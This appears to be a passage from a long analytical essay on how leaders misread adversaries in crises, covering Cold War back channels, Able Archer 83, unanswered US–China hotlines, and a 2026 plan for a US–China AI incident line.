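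Dobrynin, meanwhile, was interpreting the Americans for Moscow. His *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft* (1973) explained the alert as a way to distract attention from Watergate and from Israel's behavior. So each side's advisers thought the other side was using Watergate. Dobrynin was partly right, because Schlesinger did want to show that a government in trouble at home could still react. But he missed that people in the Situation Room were truly afraid.

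The next morning, American intelligence intercepted a Soviet diplomatic message that seemed to mean that troops were on their way to Cairo. That misreading could have restarted the crisis, but Quandt recalls that Kissinger immediately asked Dobrynin and learned that the supposed troops were a small group of ceasefire observers. In a letter that day, which Dobrynin copied into his *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger* (1973), Brezhnev put their number at 70 and offered to have them work with American observers.

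### Would a leader do better alone?

A hotline partly allows leaders to read an adversary's messages themselves, which can seem desirable after 1973. Miller points out that it bypasses the normal policy process by design, and he considers this a drawback because it can shut out most of the government.

Cutting out the advisers as well would probably not have helped in either crisis. Nixon was in no state to read the letter calmly on the evening of 24 October, and in his memoirs he called it a "scarcely veiled threat" of intervention, much as Kissinger did. Without Thompson, Kennedy would have had less reason to think the first offer was still open. A leader who cannot read the original also needs a translator, and without advisers he has nobody to point out his prejudices.

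The two meetings differed in how much disagreement reached the person in charge. Thompson contradicted Kennedy in front of his colleagues. In 1973 Kissinger ran the meeting, and a member of his staff later joked that the principals had been "Kissinger, Kissinger, and Schlesinger." The 1973 group needed someone whose job was to argue that Brezhnev's main message was the one that took up most of his letter. That person might have lost the argument, and perhaps should have, given the airborne divisions, but the others would at least have had to say what evidence would change their minds.

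They could also have asked Brezhnev what he meant. In *Record of a Conversation with A. Haig* (1973), Dobrynin complained that Washington never asked Moscow about the matter by letter, by telephone or over the hotline before it alerted its forces. He had an interest in making the Americans look reckless, and Brezhnev might have kept up his bluff if they had asked. But Kissinger and his deputy were already telephoning Dobrynin almost every hour that night to ask Moscow to do nothing until Nixon's reply arrived. They could have asked what "appropriate steps" meant in any of those calls and kept their forces on alert while they waited for the answer.

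## Can unofficial go-betweens correct a misperception when official channels fail?

Kissinger and Dobrynin had been talking privately since 1969 through a back channel, an unofficial or secret route between governments that bypasses their ordinary diplomats.

Governments use back channels partly because they can disown them. On 23 October 1962, the day after President Kennedy announced that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba, his brother Robert, the attorney general, visited Dobrynin. He said he had come on his own initiative, but his *Memorandum From Attorney General Kennedy to President Kennedy* (1962) reports that he made the points the president had suggested. A go-between also avoids foreign ministry drafting, in which officials tend to remove anything risky from a message. And he can offer a concession that his leader could not risk making in public, though the person who hears the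 offer may be unable to find out whether it is real.

### Bolshakov's assurance

Georgi Bolshakov was a Soviet military intelligence officer at the embassy in Washington. Robert Kennedy met him on a park bench near the Justice Department in May 1961 and, as Bolshakov remembered it, suggested that Khrushchev's circle "wouldn't mind getting truthful firsthand information" from him. They met dozens of times over the next eighteen months, according to Hot Air's *We may owe our lives to a back channel with Russia* (2017), a repost of an article by journalist Evan Thomas. Advisers had warned the Kennedys against relying on State Department bureaucrats.

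In the summer of 1962, Khrushchev gave Bolshakov an oral message for the president. An editor's note to Dobrynin's *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to USSR Foreign Ministry* (1962) summarizes the messages sent through this channel that summer and autumn. Khrushchev promised not to send offensive weapons to Cuba or cause any disruption before the American congressional elections in November, although he was already shipping the missiles.

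Bolshakov probably did not know about the missiles in Cuba. Dobrynin, who had given Robert Kennedy a similar assurance about six weeks before their meeting on 23 October, later said he had not known either. A messenger who believes a false message shows no signs of lying. Robert Kennedy could learn from dozens of meetings whether Bolshakov was sincere, but not whether Khrushchev had told Bolshakov the truth.

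American spy planes exposed the lie. In his *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962), Robert Kennedy reports telling Dobrynin on 27 October that if the planes had respected Cuban airspace, "we would still be believing what he and Khrushchev had said." The Kennedys stopped using Bolshakov. On 5 November the columnist Joseph Alsop described the deception in *The Washington Post*. Dobrynin told Moscow that only Robert Kennedy could have supplied some of the details.

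### Lunch at the Occidental

On 26 October John Scali, a reporter for ABC News, had lunch in Washington with Aleksandr Feklisov, the KGB's station chief, who went by the name of Fomin. According to Scali's notes, Feklisov asked what he thought of a settlement in which the Soviet Union would dismantle its missile bases under UN supervision, Fidel Castro would promise never to accept offensive weapons, and the United States would pledge not to invade Cuba. Secretary of State Dean Rusk thought this was the first concrete offer from the Soviet leadership. Khrushchev's letter of the same day was vaguer, and Kennedy's advisers used Feklisov's terms to fill in the details. That evening Scali told Feklisov that the highest authority in Washington saw real possibilities in the proposal.

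In *Using KGB Documents*, Fursenko and Naftali compare Scali's account with Feklisov's cable to Moscow, which nearly reverses the roles. In the cable, Scali is frightened and wonders aloud why Castro couldn't offer to remove the missiles in return for a guarantee against attack, so each man attributed the idea to the other. Feklisov's memoirs don't settle who proposed it, because in them he denies that the two discussed any solution at lunch, which contradicts his own cable. Fursenko and Naftali suspect that both men picked up a formula the UN Secretary-General had been suggesting since 24 October.

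The KGB's files strongly suggest that Moscow did not start the exchange. Feklisov waited until about midnight to send his cable, and it reached KGB headquarters at 2:20 p.m. Moscow time on 27 October, nearly a day after Khrushchev sent his first letter. Deciphering and summarizing it took an hour, and the cable then sat in the KGB chairman's office for four more hours. By the time the Foreign Ministry received a copy, Khrushchev had sent his second letter. President Kennedy was convinced that Feklisov spoke for Khrushchev, but Khrushchev did not know about the conversation.

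In an interview with WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, Scali recalled wondering in the cab why the Russians would choose him. He telephoned a friend at the FBI to ask whether Fomin was important enough to bring such a proposal. The question was sensible, but Scali could learn only Feklisov's rank from the answer. A KGB station chief could have carried an offer from Khrushchev, but his rank didn't show that this offer came from Khrushchev.

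The mistake did little harm because the terms were, mostly by luck, close to what Khrushchev accepted two days later. If Feklisov had suggested more generous terms over lunch, Washington might have taken Khrushchev's real position as a retreat from a promise.

Go-betweens may also have misled Moscow. The American Interest's *The Dangers of Back Channels* (2017) says that two other journalists, Frank Holeman and Charles Bartlett, met Bolshakov on 23 October at Robert Kennedy's request. By Bolshakov's account, both suggested trading the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba. President Kennedy had said the day before that he would discuss the Jupiters only after Moscow agreed to withdraw its missiles. He apparently never authorized the suggestion, though the journalists may have garbled a more careful version of it. The essay argues that their hints, along with a newspaper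 column by Walter Lippmann, probably encouraged Khrushchev to demand the trade publicly on 27 October, which made that day much more dangerous.

The case against the journalists is incomplete. Soviet deputy premier Anastas Mikoyan told the Cubans that his colleagues had not thought of such a trade until Lippmann raised it, according to Raymond Garthoff's introduction to Soviet documents in the same bulletin as Fursenko and Naftali's article. But Mikoyan was then hiding a secret agreement about Turkey from Castro, so he is a poor witness on where the idea came from.

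### Two accounts of one conversation

Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin met alone at the Justice Department on the evening of 27 October. Dobrynin's *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962) is dated the same day, and Kennedy's memorandum to Rusk is dated 30 October. Both accounts say that Kennedy wanted an answer by the next day and offered a pledge not to invade Cuba, but they differ on much of the rest.

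| Subject | Kennedy's memorandum | Dobrynin's cable |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in Turkey | No deal is possible, and NATO must decide; a crossed-out sentence says the matter could be resolved in four or five months | The president sees no insurmountable difficulty, but needs four to five months and cannot say anything in public |
| The deadline | "Not an ultimatum," but "a statement of fact" | "A request, and not an ultimatum" |
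| If the United States attacks | There will be dead Russians as well as dead Americans | Moscow will respond somewhere in Europe, and millions will die |
| American generals | No mention | Some are "itching for a fight" |

Dobrynin's version is more believable on Turkey. He had little reason to invent a concession that his government would then expect Washington to deliver. Dobrynin's *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin* (1962) reports that Robert Kennedy confirmed the understanding about Turkey on 30 October, the date on Kennedy's memorandum to Rusk denying any deal. Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, who edited Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir of the crisis, admitted in 1989 that the original diary was "very explicit" about the deal and that he had cut the passage, according to accounts collected by the National Security Archive.

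McGeorge Bundy wrote that the nine men who knew of the assurance agreed to tell nobody else, and that any Soviet mention of it would cancel it. His list omits Vice President Lyndon Johnson, who became president thirteen months later. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* recounts how Kennedy misled three former presidents about the deal. On 29 October Dobrynin brought an unsigned letter from Khrushchev that put the understanding in writing. According to his *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962), Robert Kennedy thought the letter did not properly describe the conversation, and he gave it back the next day. Dobrynin reported that Robert Kennedy feared for his political career if such a letter came to light.

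Even this message changed as people retold it. In Khrushchev's memoirs, Robert Kennedy warns that the army might overthrow the president and seize power. Dobrynin's cable mentions only hotheads among the generals and pressure to return fire. Rusk thought that Khrushchev had either misunderstood the remark or deliberately misused it. Khrushchev may also have misremembered it, since he recorded his memoirs years later.

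How much the meeting achieved is uncertain. The American Interest notes that Khrushchev had decided to give in and told his colleagues so before Dobrynin's report arrived. It considers the warning of an imminent attack the main message and the Jupiters secondary. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, quoted by the National Security Archive, think the combination of threat and concession made it easier for Khrushchev to retreat. Both views may be right, because a leader who has decided to withdraw still has to settle how fast and on what terms. Dobrynin's report gave Khrushchev a reason to hurry and a concession he could mention to his colleagues.

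The American Interest also objects to calling this a back channel, because the president and his senior advisers planned what Robert Kennedy would say, and his message accompanied a formal letter. The objection is fair. Kennedy was the go-between who helped most in 1962, and he was also the closest to being an official channel.

### A warning from a spy

In 1983 Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, acted as a go-between without Moscow's knowledge. He reported that Soviet leaders feared a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB was telling its foreign stations to look for signs of one under a project called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack." From 7 to 11 November NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Gordievsky later said that KGB headquarters had sent urgent telegrams to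 its stations during the exercise, and that Moscow feared the countdown to a real war might have begun.

A spy's report has some of the appeal of Jervis's indices, since the adversary did not mean anyone to read it. But a spy can only report a false belief, not correct it. Gordievsky could not tell Moscow that NATO had no plans to attack, so any correction had to come through another channel.

Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, took the warning seriously, according to Unredacted's *British Documents Confirm UK Alerted US to Danger of Able Archer 83* (2013). In March 1984 British intelligence reached "no firm conclusion," but could not rule out that some Soviet officers had mistaken the exercise for a real threat. Sir Robert Armstrong, the cabinet secretary, advised Thatcher that the Soviet response had not looked like a drill, because it took place over a major Soviet holiday,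 involved real military activity, and was confined to the part of Europe that the exercise covered. Thatcher told officials to consider urgently how to raise the danger with the Americans. By May they had drafted a proposal that NATO routinely notify Moscow of exercises involving nuclear weapons. One official thought this was a good idea regardless of how reliable the intelligence was.

Washington was less impressed, and its own estimate that May concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The version for other NATO allies left out Able Archer, although they had taken part in it. Unredacted attributes the omission partly to protecting Gordievsky and partly to fear that West Germany would waver over accepting new American missiles. As a result, the allies, who were best placed to make the next exercise less alarming, did not learn that this one might have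 caused alarm.

Reagan's reaction is less clear. In his diary for 18 November 1983, he wrote that the Soviets were paranoid about being attacked and that the United States should assure them no one in Washington was planning an attack. In early 1984, he asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or were just "huffing and puffing," according to the National Security Archive. Torigian (2021), in *H-Diplo Article Review 1024*, concludes that Reagan's belief in a war scare helped push him toward steadier relations.

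Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, disagreed. In a 1988 memorandum that the State Department has published, he recalled several discussions with Reagan about reports of Soviet fear, some of which were later linked to Gordievsky. But he said that Reagan had always planned to build up American strength first and negotiate later, and that Gordievsky had no influence on the conciliatory speech of January 1984. McFarlane had an interest in presenting the policy as consistent, but the diary entry predates the British assessment by four months, so the assessment cannot explain it. Gordievsky probably had a clearer effect on Thatcher than on Reagan.

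### How frightened was Moscow?

The argument that the fear was real rests partly on what Soviet forces did. In early November 1983, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany received orders to arm aircraft and keep them at thirty minutes' readiness. A later American intelligence report said that Soviet air units in Poland had prepared "for immediate use of nuclear weapons." Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, advised his commander not to raise the American alert in response. He later wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had seen all the evidence. Gordievsky knew nothing about the Soviet alert, so his account and the alert are independent evidence.

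In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an outside panel that reviews American intelligence, concluded after more than 75 interviews that the 1984 estimates had been far too confident. The board believed Soviet leaders had seen a growing chance of an American first strike. The National Security Archive's *Soviet Side 1983 War Scare* (2018) accepts that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch, but argues that the risk of war through miscalculation had risen.

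The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, thinks the Able Archer near-miss is a myth. He finds that most accounts of it depend on Gordievsky's recollections, and that nobody has found the telegrams in the archives. RYaN was still a research project in 1983, and the KGB and its allies did not settle its list of 292 warning signs until 1986. East German and Czechoslovak military intelligence knew the exercise's script and described it calmly. The Politburo's next meeting, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic business. Miles adds that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the nuclear stage that could have hidden an attack.

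Miles makes a strong case against the claim that Moscow nearly launched a preemptive strike, but a weaker one against the claim that some Soviet commanders were worried enough to take precautions. The Soviet and KGB archives remain mostly closed, and retired generals have reason to remember being calm. Miles reads the alert as ordinary signaling, but loading aircraft for war would also make sense to a commander who thought an attack was unlikely and could not rule it out.

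The KGB may have created some of the fear itself. Its foreign stations had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it, and Gordievsky thought that his London colleagues' reports in the summer of 1983 might have fed the hysteria. Headquarters would then have received its own suspicions back as if they were new evidence. In a memorandum that the State Department reprints, CIA analysts speculated that Yuri Andropov, the KGB chief who became Soviet leader in 1982, had exaggerated the threat to win the military's support. Others thought Moscow wanted the West to notice its alarm and soften its policies. If so, an honest spy inside the KGB would have passed the exaggeration on to London in good faith, as Bolshakov had passed on Khrushchev's promise.

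### Authority, access and a record of accuracy

Robert Kennedy's authority was never in doubt on 27 October. He was the president's brother, he went straight back to the White House, and he gave Dobrynin a direct telephone number there for the reply. Feklisov, by contrast, repeatedly asked Scali whether he spoke for the White House, and had only Scali's word that he did.

A go-between needs access to the leaders on both sides. Feklisov reached the US president within hours, through Scali and Rusk, but could not get a cable past his own chairman's office in time. The KGB's approach to Garthoff through Sedov in 1967 also came too late to matter.

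A record of accuracy is the riskiest of the three qualifications to rely on. It gives a leader good reason to trust a go-between's routine reports, but it also makes the go-between ideal for passing on one important lie. Bolshakov was no longer useful after his false assurance damaged his record. Dobrynin had given the same assurance, but Robert Kennedy kept using him, presumably because on 27 October he needed Dobrynin only to report faithfully to Moscow, not to vouch for anything.

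The obvious safeguard is for the other government to repeat the message through an official channel. Khrushchev tried to do this with his letter of 29 October, but Robert Kennedy handed the letter back because President Kennedy could no longer have denied the promise once it was in writing.

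## Why have US–China crisis lines so often gone unanswered?

In October 1950 China's premier, Zhou Enlai, warned the United States that China would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, the line that divided the two Koreas. He sent the warning through India's ambassador in Beijing, K. M. Panikkar, whom American officials distrusted as too friendly to the Communists. Washington had no embassy in Beijing and did not ask the Chinese whether the warning was serious. The troops crossed, and China attacked. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) cites the episode as a good reason for Washington to keep seeking direct crisis lines with Beijing.

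The two governments now have several such lines, but in most of their crises since 1999, Chinese officials have answered late or not at all. American messages have therefore tended to fail at the first of the six steps, before anyone in Beijing had to decide whether to believe them.

### The channels

| Date | Channel | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | Naval and air officers, in regular talks on safety at sea |
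| April 1998 | Secure telephone link | The two presidents |
| 2008 | Defense Telephone Link, with video from 2015 | Defense ministers and senior officers |
| 2014 | Two nonbinding memoranda, one on giving notice of major military activities and one on how ships and aircraft should behave when they meet | The two militaries, which can send the notices over the Defense Telephone Link |
| 2016 | Hotline on cybercrime | Law enforcement and security officials |
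| 2020 | Crisis Communications Working Group | Defense officials |
| 2024 | Video call between theater commanders | The American commander in the Pacific and the Chinese commander for the south |

The two countries have usually negotiated these channels after a confrontation. Talks on the presidents' line began after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996. Washington proposed the defense link in the early 2000s, and Beijing agreed to it only in February 2008, after a year in which China destroyed a satellite in a weapons test and refused to let American warships shelter from a storm in Hong Kong. Freeman and McFarland conclude that Beijing finds negotiating a crisis line useful for repairing relations but has much less interest in using one during a crisis. The dates fit that view, but they also fit the simpler explanation that both governments notice during a crisis that they need a better line.

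The Defense Telephone Link is a secure line between the US and Chinese defense establishments. Kurt Campbell, President Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that the few times Americans had tried the hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room. The two staffs usually arrange calls in advance, so Beijing can also decline a call before it is placed.

### Calls that Beijing did not take

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. President Bill Clinton called his Chinese counterpart, Jiang Zemin, to say it was an accident. Although the leaders' line had been set up a year earlier, Jiang refused the call for several days and suspended military contacts. He eventually talked to Clinton, and in June an American envoy went to Beijing to explain how the CIA had chosen the wrong building. The Chinese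 government rejected the explanation, so the delay may have made little difference to what Beijing believed.

It probably mattered more on 1 April 2001, when an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on the island with 24 people aboard, whom China held for 11 days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers. He called repeatedly, and according to Freeman and McFarland the foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer. Each government blamed the other's pilot. Some American officials later suspected that officers on Hainan had given Beijing a false account to protect themselves. If they did, Prueher's call was one of the few ways Chinese leaders could hear a different account before committing themselves to the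 first one.

In December 2016, a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. The ship's crew acknowledged the Americans' radio requests to return the drone, then ignored them. Neither side seems to have used the Defense Telephone Link.

In 2021, US and Chinese defense leaders failed to talk partly because of a dispute over rank. That May, the *Financial Times* reported that Lloyd Austin, the new US secretary of defense, had asked three times to speak to General Xu Qiliang, without success. Xu was a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces. Chinese state media replied that the request breached protocol because Austin's counterpart was the defense minister, Wei Fenghe. Austin did not speak to Wei until April 2022.

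When Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Austin and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, both failed to reach their Chinese counterparts. China held large exercises around the island and canceled three sets of military talks. But Biden and Xi Jinping had spoken for more than two hours the week before, and each knew what the other objected to. American officials told Freeman and McFarland that it was like "watching two trains on a collision path," with each government convinced that it was within its rights. A telephone call could not have removed that disagreement, but it could have helped with the narrower question of how far the exercises would go.

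The balloon crisis of February 2023 involved more real uncertainty. A Chinese high-altitude balloon drifted across the United States, and an American fighter shot it down on 4 February. Austin immediately asked for a call over the Defense Telephone Link, which the Americans thought existed for such incidents. Wei refused, and his ministry said that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. Beijing maintained that the craft was a civilian weather balloon that the wind had blown off course. Milley said later that year that it was a spy balloon, but that winds had probably carried it over the United States. If Milley was right, the Chinese explanation was false about the balloon's purpose but true about its route, and Wei passed up an early chance to tell Austin that the route was unintended.

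In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts. A year later, China's defense minister, Dong Jun, declined to meet Austin at a conference in Laos. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, described this as the first breakdown in a year. China blamed American arms sales to Taiwan.

### What Milley told Li

The clearest success came before most of these failures. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared President Trump would attack China to win votes in the presidential election, which was days away. Rumors had circulated in the press that American drones might strike Chinese-held islands in the South China Sea. Pentagon officials later told the news site Axios that Beijing had also been getting bad information from its own intelligence sources. This is close to a manipulated threat perception,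 although nobody has shown that anyone planted the story.

The Pentagon learned of the worry partly through unofficial meetings of scholars and retired officers, according to Freeman and McFarland. Defense Secretary Mark Esper had his staff send a quiet reassurance. On 29 October Wu Qian, a spokesman for China's defense ministry, announced that Esper had denied the drone story through military channels and said the United States did not want a crisis. The next day Milley called General Li Zuocheng, the chief of China's Joint Staff Department, whom he had known for about five years.

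Milley described the call to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 28 September 2021. He said that he was certain Trump had not intended to attack China, that Esper had directed him to tell the Chinese this, and that eight people sat in on the call. He summed up his message to Li as "We are not going to attack you."

On 31 December the Chinese asked for a second call, which took place on 8 January 2021, two days after Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol. Eleven people sat in, and Milley testified that he told the secretary of state, the White House chief of staff and the acting secretary of defense about the call soon afterward. The Chinese had requested it six days before the riot, though accounts often treat it as a response to the riot. Milley did have to explain the riot to Li. The Chinese also waited eight days for the conversation, which is a long time if they feared an attack.

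The calls became public through *Peril* (2021), a book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa. The angriest objection was to Milley's promise, reported in the book, to call Li ahead of time if the United States were going to attack. He made it in October 2020. Trump said this would be treason if true, and that he had never thought of attacking China. Vicky Hartzler, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, told Milley that the promise was worthy of his resignation. Milley answered that before any attack, Li's own intelligence would see a build-up and there would be many calls back and forth, and that he had been trying to calm Li down.

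Others objected that Milley had no authority to conduct diplomacy. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs advises the president and commands no troops. Milley has a good defense for the October call, because his civilian superior told him to reassure the Chinese. The January call is harder to defend. Milley testified that he had coordinated it with the staff of Christopher Miller, the acting secretary of defense, but Miller said he had not authorized it and never would have. Both statements could be true if the staff did not tell Miller what they had agreed to.

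The argument about authority also affects how much Li should have believed Milley. If the United States had been planning a surprise attack, it would have had good reason to let a friendly general deny it, perhaps without telling him about the plan. Milley's words were therefore mostly weak evidence. His promise to call ahead may have carried more weight, because Li could see that an American general would be in trouble if it got out. Woodward and Costa also report that in January Milley recommended that the American commander in the Pacific postpone exercises that the Chinese might find threatening, and the commander did. The postponement may also have carried more weight, because China could check it for itself.

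The calls' effect on Chinese beliefs is uncertain. Freeman and McFarland count the October call as a success. *Peril* reports that Li believed Milley in October but was still rattled after the January call. Both accounts depend on American sources. Wu's statement is the best Chinese evidence, but it came before Milley's call. It shows that Beijing had received Esper's denial and was willing to publicize it, but not that Xi believed it. The request of 31 December suggests that some of the fear remained, or at least that Li found the first conversation worth repeating. Trump left office in January without attacking, which would have ended the fear of an election-season attack even if Milley had never called.

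### Why the phone goes unanswered

Chinese officials often say that the Americans are asking for the wrong thing. If American ships and aircraft did not patrol near China, they would not encounter Chinese ones, and nobody would need a hotline. Li Shangfu, who became defense minister in March 2023, said much the same at a security conference in Singapore that June. On this view, a crisis line is a "seatbelt for speeders" that makes reckless driving safer and therefore more common, an effect economists call moral hazard. The argument is reasonable for rules on encounters at sea, which do make patrols less risky. It is much weaker for the balloon, because the intruder was Chinese.

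Beijing also cuts off military contacts as a punishment, as it did after the Belgrade bombing, Pelosi's visit and the arms sales of 2024. Suspending talks lets it show anger without moving any forces. Beijing has complained of American sanctions too, and Li Shangfu, who had been under them since 2018 for buying Russian weapons, refused to meet Austin in Singapore while they remained in place.

Freeman and McFarland connect this behavior to Chinese military writings that treat a crisis as an opportunity to show resolve and gain leverage. A government that wants its rival to worry gives up leverage if it quickly reassures them. This is a worse problem for a hotline than bad temper, because Beijing may understand what the Americans fear and prefer to leave them afraid.

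A third explanation is party control. In the Chinese system, information flows down more easily than up, and lower-ranking officials who talk to a foreign government on their own initiative risk being accused of foreign influence. So nobody speaks until the top leaders have consulted and agreed on a position, which can take days. This explains the 12-hour delay in 2001 well, but not what happened in February 2023, when the defense ministry already had a position and chose to publish it instead of telling Austin.

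The two systems also lack equivalent posts. The American secretary of defense is second only to the president in the chain of command, while the Chinese defense minister handles relations with foreign militaries and does not command troops. Austin therefore had a practical reason to ask for Xu in 2021. But Xu outranked the minister in the party, and a general who takes calls from foreign politicians is in an awkward position. Only Xi, who chairs the Central Military Commission, could have given an answer that committed China.

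Some Chinese scholars give reasons that have more to do with power. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that Washington and Moscow were roughly equal in military strength, while China is weaker than the United States and so cannot risk being as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University, whom Freeman and McFarland quote, says that Beijing puts building its retaliatory forces ahead of "reassurance and risk reduction" and wants "a high level of secrecy." Chinese officials add that crisis lines distract from what they consider the root cause of instability, Washington's lack of respect for China's political system and core interests. China has since grown much stronger, which should weaken Hu's argument, but it is hard to tell from outside whether this has made Chinese officers more willing to talk.

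No single explanation fits every case, but Freeman and McFarland's comparison of 2020 and 2023 suggests that it matters whether Beijing wants information. The party controlled who could speak in both years, and the two sides' official posts matched no better in 2020. The difference was that in 2020 Beijing thought it might be attacked and wanted to find out, whereas in 2023 it was angry and the Americans had the questions. Two cases are limited evidence, but if the pattern holds, the line may work better in the most dangerous kind of crisis, when China itself fears war, than in the smaller incidents that could lead to one. It would also be much better at correcting China's false beliefs about the United States than American false beliefs about China.

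Frequent silence also makes each unanswered call weaker evidence that China is planning an attack. As an invented example, suppose an American president thinks there is a 20% chance that Chinese exercises around Taiwan are cover for an invasion, and calls Xi. If Xi would ignore the call 90% of the time when he was planning to invade and 80% of the time when he was not, then by Bayes' rule his silence should raise the president's estimate only to about 22% (0.18 / 0.82). If Chinese leaders usually answered, and the figures were instead 60% and 10%, the same silence should raise it to 60% (0.12 / 0.20). But Freeman and McFarland suggest that American officials learned from the Soviet hotline to expect a swift reply, and an official with that expectation could read an ordinary Chinese silence as a sign of war.

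Freeman and McFarland discuss a proposal by Christian Ruhl, a specialist in global risks, to add a text line that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without replying to it. A Chinese duty officer could then confirm that a warning had arrived while his superiors decided how to respond. This would ease the problems of party control and mismatched posts, but it would do little when a government cuts off contact to make a point. For those cases, Freeman and McFarland recommend channels too obscure to be worth suspending, such as the ambassadors' talks that began under President Eisenhower. Those talks, which some accounts describe as "structured shouting matches," continued for years while the two governments did not recognize each other.

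### The military memorandum of 2026

After meeting Dong in November 2025, US Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth announced that the two countries would open new military channels. Freeman and McFarland called this a ritual and expected little from it. The following September, Xi made a state visit to Washington, and the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible," according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). China's one-page statement contained few details, the Associated Press noted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In the same report, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level and military talks as an attempt to make stability more durable than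 the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

The working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon official responsible for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the Chinese military's international cooperation office. They discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Americans call the meeting annual, but the group dates from 2020 and the Chinese call this its fourth meeting, so it has evidently skipped some years.

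China's defense ministry gave its own version on 13 November, which Global Times (2026) published. Its spokesperson, Chen Xi, said the two sides had discussed how to carry out what the presidents had agreed and "avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation." Chen said China valued strategic communication with the US military and hoped the Americans would "properly manage differences." The language is friendlier than in 2023, but "differences" in such statements usually include Taiwan, so Beijing still has its old reason for breaking off contact.

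The negotiators hoped to finish the memorandum before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Two days after Chen's statement, the Russian magazine Профиль, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that disagreements inside the US administration were slowing the talks. A delay on the American side would be a change from the 2000s, when the Americans waited years for Beijing to accept the Defense Telephone Link.

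Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes their show of warmth in detail. No report of a signed memorandum had appeared by 5 December 2026. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later in December, which gives the negotiators another deadline.

Signing the memorandum would be a modest step. The two governments have not published its terms, and a memorandum that sets up or improves a channel need not require anyone to answer. The Washington–Moscow agreement of 1963 contained no such requirement either, and that hotline worked in 1967 because both leaders wanted to talk.

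### A line for AI incidents

At the September summit, the two countries also agreed to set up a new kind of hotline, for incidents involving artificial intelligence, and to hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported. In the official English texts, the White House wrote of "SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council of "AI incidents," according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for AI, so the governments probably mean the same thing. But they will have to agree on what counts as an incident, and one term could easily sound narrower than the other.

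Researchers had proposed such a line shortly before the summit. Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, takes part in a dialogue on AI and security that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, a Reuters report, describes the scenario that worries him. One country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious network activity. The other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone has worked out what happened. Jiang wants a dedicated military hotline over which a government could quickly say that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, his American counterpart in the dialogue, also wants only humans to decide whether to start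 the most dangerous cyberattacks.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before an AI crisis happens. The history of the Defense Telephone Link supports this advice, since the two countries had had the link for 15 years when the Chinese balloon appeared in 2023, and Washington's call still went unanswered.

As of December, no government announcement or news report had described the AI channel in operation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side on the subject, said on 10 November that Washington and Beijing had agreed to open a direct line for warning each other of serious incidents. He said in a speech that the wider dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*,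 2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week after Bessent's speech, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent did report one result from Shenzhen, an agreement that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

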